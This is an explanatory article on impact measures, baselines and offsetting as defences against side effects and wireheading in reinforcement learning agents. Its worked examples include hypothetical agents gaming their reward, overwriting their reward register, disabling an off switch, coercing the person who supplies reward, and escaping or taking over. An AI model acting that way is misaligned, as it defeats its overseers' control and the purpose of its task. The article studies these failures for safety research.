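# Impact measures, conservatism and counterfactual utility as defences against side effects and wireheading

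## Side effects and wireheading: what goes wrong and why

Side effects and wireheading are two ways an artificial agent can go wrong while pursuing a badly specified goal. A side effect is a change the agent makes to the world that its task did not require, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Wireheading is when the agent interferes with the process that computes or reports its reward, so that the reward rises whether or not the agent does anything useful. Most research on these problems uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

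### The terms, with one robot

A robot stands in a doorway holding a box, which it has to put on a table across the room. By convention, the *agent* is only the part of the robot that makes decisions. Everything the agent interacts with is the *environment*, including the robot's own motors and sensors.

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the box is, and whether the cat is asleep. The robot's camera supplies only an *observation*, which may leave some of this out. At each time step the robot takes an *action*. It can step forward, turn, let go of the box, or do nothing, which papers call the *no-op*. The environment then passes into a new state, partly because of the action and partly because of changes the robot didn't cause, such as the cat waking up. A *policy* is the rule that picks the robot's action in each state,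 either outright or by assigning probabilities to several actions. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, or MDP.

The *reward function* turns each step into a number. The designers of this robot have written a very simple one: 10 points when the box reaches the table, and 0 for every other step. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening lesson of an introduction to reinforcement learning, gives the usual formula for the total, which is called the *return*:

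$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the agent runs forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first step, 9 on the second and 8.1 on the third.

Suppose the straight route to the table takes three steps and the way round takes five. The reward comes with the last step, so the straight route has a return of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, and the way round has a return of $0.9^4 \times 10$, or about 6.56.

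The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. Under the best policy the doorway has a value of 8.1. The *Q-value* of an action is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. If the robot acts as well as possible after its first move, a first step along the straight route has a Q-value of 8.1, and a first step on the way round has one of 6.56. A single equation ties the two notions together:

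$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma V^*(s')\,]$$

The Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, $s'$. (The stars mean "under the best policy", and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random outcomes.) One step along the straight route gives no immediate reward and leaves the robot in a state worth 9, so its Q-value is again $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. An agent that knows its Q-values can simply take the action with the highest one, without further planning.

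### Changes that the task did not require

If a vase stands on the straight route, the robot's calculation doesn't change, because the reward function has no term for vases, and so the robot walks through the vase.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare this case with that of an agent that has to break some eggs to make an omelette. Breaking the eggs is as irreversible as breaking the vase, but the task requires it, whereas the robot can reach the table without breaking the vase if it takes slightly longer. A good safeguard should therefore protect the vase but still let the agent make the omelette. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna defined a side effect as "an impact on the environment that's unnecessary for achieving its objective".

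"Unnecessary" is a matter of degree, however. The detour lowers the robot's return by about 1.5 points. If it took away nearly all of the return, owners would disagree about whether to spare the vase or get the box. The definition also covers welcome changes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the usual starting point for later work on side effects, treated avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests. It said there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

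The obvious repair is to add the vase to the reward function. A penalty of 5 for breaking it on the first step lowers the value of the straight route from 8.1 to 3.1, so the robot now goes round. But the robot could damage many other things in the room. Amodei and colleagues mention an electrical socket that it might short out and walls that it might damage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for such problems, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. A software agent needs an entirely different list. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a program that should remove a computer virus without deleting other files. Designers can add a penalty for each of these, but they will tend to discover missing penalties when the damage happens. Krakovna and colleagues accept that hand-written penalties may be sufficient for an agent that works in a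 narrow set of environments. They doubt that the method can keep up as environments become more complex and varied, because it takes so much human input.

A blanket rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable does no better. It would stop the agent from breaking the vase, but also from making an omelette, however high the reward.

### The frame problem

Researchers in logic-based AI met a similar difficulty decades earlier. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem*, which is how to write down an action's effects without also writing down everything the action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. If someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that the object in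 the garden is blue. From the two rules, classical logic yields only that the object is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Each such non-effect needs its own axiom, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require almost 100,000 axioms.

Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem. Their solutions assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, a default called the common sense law of inertia.

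Amodei and colleagues noted the frame problem's resemblance to side effects in a footnote, and only as an intuition. The resemblance is real, since in both cases too many things should stay unchanged for anyone to list them all. The logicians' solution does not carry over directly, because the law of inertia is a rule for predicting. The robot in the doorway may correctly predict that the vase will break, but its reward has no term that penalises the breakage. The form of the solution may still transfer, as a default in favour of leaving things as they are, with exceptions for whatever the task requires.

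Such a default raises an old problem of deciding which changes are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The relevant change is that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related point by inventing a property, by which a particle counts as a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on. Flicking the switch therefore changes an astronomical number of particles. No sensible designer would penalise a robot for this, so a formula that adds up changes needs a rule for excluding fridgeons.

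### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), written by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, matters to this history mainly for how it framed the subject. It discusses accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, without relying on scenarios about superintelligence. It names five research problems and illustrates each with a fictional robot that cleans an office. Two of the five, side effects and reward hacking, arise because the designers wrote down the wrong objective. In such cases, the paper warns, harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A more capable learner will only pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

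Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons for treating side effects as one general problem instead of leaving them to the designer of each system. First, side effects are similar across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty learned on one job might work on another. Second, people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. The second argument is plausible for a tidy office but weaker when the robot is there because something is already wrong, as in a flooded kitchen.

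The paper proposed ways to address side effects but reported no results. It suggested a first experiment in a toy room full of vases, where an agent would have to learn to avoid obstacles that nobody had told it about. Researchers have since measured side effects in language-model agents too. Krakovna argued on AXRP for continuing with the general approach because human values are complicated and hard to specify, while a rule such as "have little impact" might be easier to capture and could still prevent the worst outcomes. Krakovna counts among these the well-known thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the whole earth into paperclips, and the loss of the earth is formally a side effect.

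### Reward hacking and wireheading

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designers intended. Wireheading is one form of it. Suppose the household robot now has the job of keeping the floor clean, and its designers give it a point for every mess it clears up. The robot tips over the rubbish bin, sweeps up the contents and tips the bin over again. This is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the fault lies in the rule the designers chose. The sensors and the counter work, and every point corresponds to a mess that the robot really did clear up.

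An example of wireheading would be the robot instead getting into the memory where the counter keeps its total and writing in a larger number. The rule may have been good, but the total no longer measures the floor as it was supposed to. Many papers call this *reward tampering*.

The word "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction stories, beginning with *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), in which addicts send an electric current through a wire into the pleasure centre of the brain. The stories draw on experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts how rats in these experiments worked with great persistence to trigger electrical stimulation of their own brains.

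Some cases are hard to classify. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it can earn full reward by shutting off its camera. Amodei and colleagues attributed this to the robot's imperfect view of the room and discussed wireheading separately. But the camera is part of the process that measures whether the floor is clean, so shutting it off to earn reward is also wireheading under the definition used here.

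### The common cause

Both failures happen because a maximiser will give up any amount of something its score omits for any gain in something its score includes. The robot in the doorway compares 8.1 with 6.56, and neither figure accounts for the vase. It would still have gone through the vase if the way round had scored only a thousandth of a point less.

In the formulas, the reward function is outside the environment. In an actual robot, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, something physical has to compute the reward, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. That hardware is part of the environment, so a robot that can act on enough of its environment can act on the hardware too. Textbooks assume that the agent cannot alter the reward computation at will, but this may not be true of a physical robot.

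Suppose that the robot with the box can spend one step opening a panel and permanently setting its reward register to 10. It earns nothing on the first step and 10 on every later step, so its return is $9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + \dots = 90$. This is about eleven times the 8.1 it would get for delivering the box, and return is its only measure of success, even though it never puts the box down. When a person supplies the reward, that person takes the place of the register. Amodei and colleagues were especially concerned that an agent would then have an incentive to coerce or harm the person to get reward.

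The calculation describes an agent that knows about the register and weighs all its options. A robot that learns purely by trial and error must first find the register by chance. This helps explain why, in 2016, Amodei and colleagues expected little lasting harm from the relatively simple systems of the time, and more from agents that act over longer periods under more complicated reward functions. Formal models of tampering specify the conditions more exactly.

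Researchers have proposed three kinds of defence. *Impact measures* subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. *Conservatism* makes the agent give up some expected reward to avoid outcomes it cannot be confident are safe, either by assuming the worst or by staying close to behaviour that people already trust. *Counterfactual utilities* compute the score for specified circumstances that the agent's action cannot influence, so tampering does not raise the score.

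## Penalising change: distance between worlds and lost reachability

Most proposals for an impact measure fit a single form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, set out as follows:

$$r'(s_t) = r(s_t) - \beta\, d(s_t; b_t)$$

The agent receives its task reward $r(s_t)$ minus an impact penalty. The *baseline* $b_t$ is the state that the designers compare the actual state with. A common choice is the world as it would be at that moment if the agent had done nothing. The *deviation measure* $d$ turns the difference between the two states into a number, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much that number matters. (Some papers write $\lambda$ or $\mu$ for the weight.)

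Suppose one household robot both carries boxes and cooks, and let $d$ be the number of things it has broken. To keep the sums short, we apply the penalty once, on the first step, instead of at every step while the damage lasts. Carrying the box straight through the vase is worth $8.1 - \beta$, and the way round is still worth 6.56, so the robot goes round if $\beta$ is above 1.54. An omelette also earns 10 points on the third step, and it takes two eggs. Cooking is worth $8.1 - 2\beta$ and not cooking is worth 0, so the robot cooks if $\beta$ is below 4.05. With any weight between 1.54 and 4.05, the robot therefore makes the omelette and goes round the vase. The penalty is the same for a broken egg as for a broken vase, and the robot avoids breaking the vase only because there is another way to the table.

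Such a weight can be hard to find. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) considered the obvious method of starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warned that the safe range may be narrow enough for a single step to skip it. For example, a designer who starts at 10.5 and lowers the weight by 3 at a time gets a robot that refuses to cook at 4.5 and one that walks through the vase at 1.5. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) used the highest weight that still let the agent finish its task. This rule is sensible in a simulation, where a bad trial does no damage.

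### Coarse descriptions of the world

Counting broken things requires someone to specify which things count. A more general method would measure the distance between two complete descriptions of the world, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the result depends on how the world is described. For example, a spinning fan is always changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it includes only that the fan is on. In the most detailed description possible, everything an agent does rearranges particles, and the differences grow with time.

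Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a measure that would hold even for a very powerful AI. They imagined that a signal switches the AI on after passing through something slightly unreliable, such as an unstable gas. Call the signal's arrival $X$ and its failure $\neg X$. Because failure is possible, it makes sense to ask how probable some future is if the AI stays off. The AI's overall score is

$$U = u - \mu R$$

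where $u$ is its score for the task and $R$ (a penalty here, not a reward) measures how far the futures given $X$ differ from the futures given $\neg X$. The task score has an upper limit, so that the AI cannot make up for an enormous penalty by producing an enormous number of paperclips.

To keep particles out of the comparison, the designers choose a very large number of variables and treat two worlds as identical if they agree on all of them. Armstrong and Levinstein's examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They thought that millions or billions of variables would be necessary, and called the method "twenty billion questions". The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, one version of the penalty is

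$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Two yes-or-no variables, for example, allow four descriptions of the world. Suppose these have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with the AI off, and 0.39, 0.31, 0.2 and 0.1 with it on. The largest difference is 0.01, so $R$ is 0.01. If the AI instead forces the world to fit the fourth description, the probabilities become 0, 0, 0 and 1, and $R$ is 0.9.

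Using probabilities deals with some of the chaos in the world. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who swings a very close election because of what was served. The consequence is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the probabilities hardly change and $R$ stays small.

Taking the largest single difference is a weak point, however. With billions of variables, every full description is extremely improbable, so an AI could move the world from one vast set of descriptions to a completely different one while each difference stayed tiny. Adding up the differences would detect this change, and Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for softer versions of the formula.

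### Which variables count

The list has to exclude variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. It can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the noise.

Deciding which of the remaining variables matter is harder. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, retell an argument about an AI whose actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that within a billion years the orbits of the planets will shift noticeably. Killing all humans would displace trivially little mass by comparison. Nobody would accept ranking the two impacts by mass, but the reason to reject that ranking comes from what people value, not from physics.

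Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which an AI runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little waste, most of it toxic, and another produces more waste, all of it harmless. The penalty favours the toxic reaction. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight just makes the AI shut the plant down. Lindner and colleagues also expect trouble with agents that predict well, because such an agent can foresee many more consequences of an ordinary movement, which raises the penalty for moving at all.

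Krakovna conceded on AXRP that a useful impact measure probably cannot be independent of human values. One example was a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special in some way. If designers have to teach the agent human preferences anyway, they might do better to teach it everything they want. Krakovna was uncertain about this, but suggested that a separate impact term would at least make the reward function easier to interpret.

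### A large effect from several low-impact systems

A strict limit on impact also rules out large benefits. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that it might rule out everything, because even the news that the AI had done something could spread and influence politics or research. They therefore looked for exceptions that people could deliberately build in, such as leaving the AI's message to its operators out of the comparison. This closes off other routes to influence, but the message itself can still be dangerous.

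One of their schemes uses several AIs. An asteroid is heading for the Earth, and a laser can deflect it if given the correct x- and y-coordinates. An AI called Alice must give the x-coordinate, but its score and penalty count only the worlds where a second AI, Bob, is off. In those worlds the laser has no y-coordinate and misses, so Alice's answer changes very little. Bob works out the y-coordinate assuming that Alice is off. In reality both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid. Escaping and taking over would have a large impact even in the worlds where Bob is off, so the penalty still discourages Alice from trying.

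The scheme works only if neither AI finds out about the other. If Alice and Bob were robots that could walk around and meet, each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on, and Armstrong and Levinstein say the robots' behaviour would probably become undefined. The scheme also shows how small impacts can add up to a large one, which is dangerous when nobody has planned it. Armstrong and Levinstein list this among their unsolved problems and suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but they call that a patch.

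### Unreachability

None of these comparisons takes account of whether a change can be undone. As Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, note, a penalty on change does not distinguish between moving a box and wedging it irreversibly in a corner. An alternative is to measure how hard it would be to get back. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, goes through the definitions one at a time, starting with the *reachability* of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

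$$\text{Reach}(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Without discounting ($\gamma_r = 1$), and in a world without chance, reachability is simply 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The *unreachability* measure is then

$$d_{UR}(s_t; b_t) = 1 - \text{Reach}(s_t; b_t)$$

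Without discounting, the robot gets no penalty for pushing a chair aside, because it can push it back, and a penalty of 1 for breaking a vase. Breaking a hundred vases also gets a penalty of 1, because once the agent has made the baseline unreachable, no further damage can raise the penalty. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this the "what the hell effect". It is worst when the task itself requires something irreversible. Once a cooking robot has broken the first egg, it gets no further penalty for breaking a vase or even setting the kitchen on fire.

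### Relative reachability

Krakovna's group at DeepMind proposed a finer measure in 2018. *Relative reachability* takes every possible state in turn, works out how much harder it is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{Reach}(b_t; s) - \text{Reach}(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$|S|$ is the number of states. A room with three vases, each either intact or broken for good, has $2^3 = 8$ states if we ignore everything else, including where the robot stands. While all three vases are intact, the robot can reach any of the eight states by breaking the right ones. Once it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is intact.

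| Vases broken | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Unreachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6/8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7/8 | 1 |

Each broken vase now adds to the penalty, but by less each time. The first adds 4/8, the second 2/8 and the third 1/8. With a weight of 10, and again applying the penalty for each vase once, the robot loses 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points. A robot that has already broken two vases will break the third rather than take a detour that loses it 1.54 points. In a room with a hundred vases, the first ten account for 99.9 per cent of the penalty for breaking them all. The "what the hell effect" returns in a weaker form, and a robot whose task requires some breakage has little reason to spare the remaining vases.

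The size of the penalty also depends on how finely the designers describe the room. If the description says only whether a vase is intact, breaking it makes half the states unreachable. If it also records which of nine places an intact vase stands in, breaking it makes nine states out of ten unreachable. Designers could correct for this by giving some states more weight, but then they need to know which states people care about.

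Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that unused options matter because people will want other things from the same room later, such as putting flowers in the vase. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, breaking the vase would do no harm. They imagined an unknown future task of reaching some state, which takes $n$ steps from where the agent has left the world and $n'$ steps from the baseline. The agent earns $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$ for the task, so it gains nothing by doing better than the baseline. Compared with the baseline, it loses $\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{\max(n, n')}$, which equals $\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n, 0)$. In a deterministic world, this is the relative reachability penalty for that state. In *Impact Regularization*, Turner and Multicore describe the hope behind the measure, which is that an agent that can still reach many states can probably still reach the right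 one.

### Repairs, gains and losses

Without discounting, there is no penalty for breaking a vase that can be glued back together, because every state is still reachable. Discounting penalises the time the repair takes. If repairing the vase takes five steps and $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, breaking it lowers the reachability of the intact state from 1 to $0.9^5$, or 0.59. Averaged over the two states, intact and broken, the penalty is 0.20, compared with 0.5 for a vase that cannot be repaired. But discounting also penalises ordinary movement, since every step takes the robot farther from some states.

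The formula ignores gains in reachability. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a shelf and the robot catches it. In the baseline the vase is broken, whereas after the catch both the intact and broken states are reachable, so the robot has lost no options and receives no penalty. If the formula used absolute differences, the penalty for catching the vase would be 1/2, the same as for breaking one that was safe. Krakovna raised the same objection to symmetric measures of distance.

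But some gains are dangerous. An agent that disables its off switch can reach more states than one that somebody has switched off, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. Attainable utility preservation, a related measure that tracks how well the agent can achieve various goals instead of which states it can reach, penalises both gains and losses. Neither measure penalises harm that leaves every option open, such as a robot playing loud music all night.

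### The cost of the calculation

Relative reachability requires a reachability value for every pair of states, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states. Three vases, each intact or broken, give 8 states and 64 pairs. Twenty vases give about a million states and more than a trillion pairs, and a real room contains much more than vases. Also, as Krakovna noted, an agent doesn't know all the states when it starts learning.

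Krakovna suggested using a sample of representative states. In the 2020 work, Krakovna and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate how reachable a state is, updating it on ten sampled states at a time. Their exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. The network version could run on that puzzle, but the agent still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without any penalty.

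### Why empowerment is not a substitute

*Empowerment* seems to offer a shortcut, since it is a single number for how much an agent can influence. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later, in other words the most information, in bits, that the actions could send through the world. Many papers use the future state in place of the sensors:

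$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the later state $S'$, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In a world without chance, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can choose between. With three intact vases and enough time, the robot can choose between eight outcomes, which gives 3 bits.

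Amodei and colleagues explained why penalising high empowerment fails to keep an agent away from positions of great influence. A button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, since it can either press the button or not. If somebody nearby writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum even though it has changed almost nothing. The agent could also lower its empowerment by destroying a vase, which removes the option of breaking it later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that a small change to the number of steps over which empowerment is measured can make its value jump.

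Rewarding high empowerment protects the vase, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues identified a different fault in penalising only a loss of empowerment relative to the baseline, which is that the agent's options can change while their number stays the same. Suppose a bowl is about to fall and break, and the robot saves it but smashes a vase. In the baseline, the robot could still have chosen whether to break the vase, and now it can choose whether to break the bowl. Its empowerment is one bit in both cases, so there is no penalty. Relative reachability compares the states one by one. One state in four, the one with an intact vase and a broken bowl, is no longer reachable, so the penalty is 1/4.

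Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) found a similar gap in measuring the power that people retain around AI systems. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, they proved that a person who can reliably attain many different goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment. But high empowerment does not guarantee that a person can reliably attain many goals. An assistant that maximises a user's empowerment may choose an interface with a great many irrelevant settings over one that lets the user attain every goal they might have.

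## The baseline: what the world is compared with

Relative reachability and the other deviation measures all need a second state to compare the actual one with. Designers have tried three baselines for the state at step $t$:

- the *starting state*, in which the agent first found the world;
- the *inaction* state, which the world would have reached by step $t$ if the agent had done nothing from the start;
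- the *stepwise inaction* state, which the world would have reached if the agent had skipped only its last action.

If only the agent changes the room, the starting state and the inaction state are the same. They differ once people or other machines change it too. Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2018 that a badly chosen baseline can give the agent a reason to do things nobody wants.

### The starting state and interference

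Their first example is a sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a conveyor belt, moving one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square elsewhere in the room. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists. The formula penalises this loss of options relative to the starting state, regardless of who caused it. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt.

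*Interference* occurs when an agent stops a change made by others because the change counts as a deviation from the baseline. People in a household constantly take irreversible actions, such as cooking, eating and throwing things away. A robot that compares the house with its starting state has some reason to prevent all of them.

### Inaction and offsetting

The inaction baseline removes this incentive. The person eats the sushi whether or not the agent acts, so there is no difference to penalise. Armstrong and Levinstein use one version of this baseline, a world in which the AI never switches on. Krakovna and colleagues use another, in which the agent takes the no-op at every step.

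A new problem appears when the task is to prevent something. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The episode lasts 20 steps. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so after a rescue the world differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalised at every step until the episode ends.

Say the agent rescues the vase on step 2, and the penalty is 1 point for each later step on which the vase is intact. If the agent then leaves the vase alone, it loses a point on each of steps 3 to 20 and ends with $50 - 18 = 32$. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks on step 5, it loses a point on each of steps 3, 4 and 5. After that the vase is broken in both worlds, so the penalty stops and the agent ends with $50 - 3 = 47$. The agent gains 15 points by undoing its rescue, which Krakovna and colleagues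 call *offsetting*.

Changing the penalty weight does not help. With a penalty of $p$ per step, keeping the vase safe is worth $50 - 18p$, while rescuing it and then putting it back is worth $50 - 3p$, which is more for every $p$ above zero. When $p$ is above 2.8, keeping the vase safe is worth less than never touching it, but rescuing it and putting it back is still worth more than never touching it until $p$ reaches 16.7.

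An intact vase can get a penalty even though it leaves more options open than a broken one. Krakovna explained on AXRP that an agent with an intact vase needs a few steps to reach the state with a broken one. A discounted measure counts those steps as a small loss. A measure that ignores time and counts only losses gives $p = 0$, so there is nothing to offset.

### Stepwise inaction and delayed effects

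With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for each change once, when it makes the change. It now gets $50 - 1 = 49$ for the rescue. On the next step the baseline includes a safe vase, so leaving the vase alone adds no penalty and putting it back would add a new one.

But this baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, skipping the most recent action would not have saved it, so the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

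The remedy is to compare two predicted futures, called *inaction rollouts*. One starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline state, and in both the agent does nothing from then on. For a target state $x$, the value of a rollout is

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ no-ops from $s$, and $V_x(s_k)$ is how easily the agent could reach $x$ from there. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it will break two steps later. Let $x$ be a state with the vase intact, $\gamma$ be 0.9, and $V_x$ be 1 until the vase breaks and 0 afterwards. The rollout from the actual state is worth $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$, and the rollout from the baseline, where the vase never breaks, is worth 1. The agent therefore pays for a difference of 0.81 when it sets the vase down, before any damage has happened. The original version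 of attainable utility preservation compared the rollouts at a single later step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after that step.

### Tests in three small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied whether the measures discounted for time and whether they counted only losses or gains as well. (They left out undiscounted attainable utility, which did not converge.)

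Two of their worlds were Sushi and Vase, described above. In the third, Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it.

The agents were tabular Q-learners, which store a separate Q-value for every action in every state. Each trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without exploration. The researchers measured performance with a score hidden from the agents, which was 1 for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the unsafe behaviour. For each combination they tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

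| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | fails Box | fails Box, and Vase if discounted | fails Box |
| Relative reachability | fails Sushi | fails Vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | passes all three |
| Attainable utility | fails Sushi | fails Vase (mixed result when counting only losses) | passes all three |

The baseline causes the failures in Sushi and Vase, while the measure causes those in Box. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and cannot restore the starting position, so unreachability is 1 for both paths. Relative reachability and attainable utility distinguish a box in a corner from one that can still be moved.

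One of the passes, in Sushi, is an accident. The agent can never restore the starting state there, so the unreachability penalty is at its maximum whatever it does, and the agent gains nothing by interfering. Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that this was an artefact of the small world.

Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so these two worlds mainly show whether a penalty makes behaviour worse. A penalty had much room to improve behaviour only in Box, where the agent scored 0 without one. Choosing the weight by the hidden score also made the test easier than real use, because designers who could compute that score would not need an impact measure. The failures are more informative than the successes, since a failure means that none of the eight weights worked.

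A fourth world had an off switch that the agent could disable. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but not when they counted gains as well.

### When people want the agent to undo something

These results favoured the stepwise baseline, but an example in Krakovna and colleagues' work on future tasks led Krakovna to stop favouring it by 2020. In the example, an agent must open the door to leave the house and go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

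The inaction rollouts predict the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty when it opens the door. But the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the vase breaks by default, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason, because the vase is intact in a world where the agent never left the house.

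*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) adds a more alarming case. An agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination, and the car will keep rolling if the agent does nothing. There is a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The agent was already penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerated, so it has no further reason to brake.

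Closing the door and braking are both offsetting, since each undoes an effect of the agent's own earlier action. They are desirable because the open door and the moving car were only means to an end, whereas the safe vase was the purpose of the task. The stepwise baseline discourages both desirable and undesirable offsetting. Krakovna's solution was to return to the inaction baseline and use the task reward to protect the purpose of the task. Instead of a single reward of 50 for the rescue, the agent could receive, say, 3 points for every step on which the vase is safe. After a penalty of 1 per step, the agent would gain 2 points for each safe step, which it would lose by putting the vase back.

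The single reward for taking the vase off the belt was poorly designed. Krakovna said on AXRP that in the first version of the Vase world, the agent collected the reward repeatedly by putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again. The designers stopped this by making the belt carry the vase out of the agent's reach.

A reward that covers the whole purpose of a task is harder to write when the task is large. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, gave the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. Patients then live longer and do things they would not have done otherwise, and all of this deviates from the inaction baseline. Krakovna suggested restarting the baseline when the agent completes its task, but called this "a bit hacky" and had no good answer to the general problem.

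### When doing nothing is unsafe

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a harmless default. Krakovna and colleagues themselves raised this objection, using the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment would crash the car. The stepwise baseline then gives the agent no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Outside simulations, it is also often unclear what "doing nothing" would mean for a machine that has no such action.

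In the discussion under her post, Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what ought to happen. It is meant to filter out events that the agent did not cause. This answer is reasonable when the default is that nobody deploys the agent, but it doesn't help a driver halfway round a bend, where the baseline needs a better policy than doing nothing, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues noted that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and using it as the baseline.

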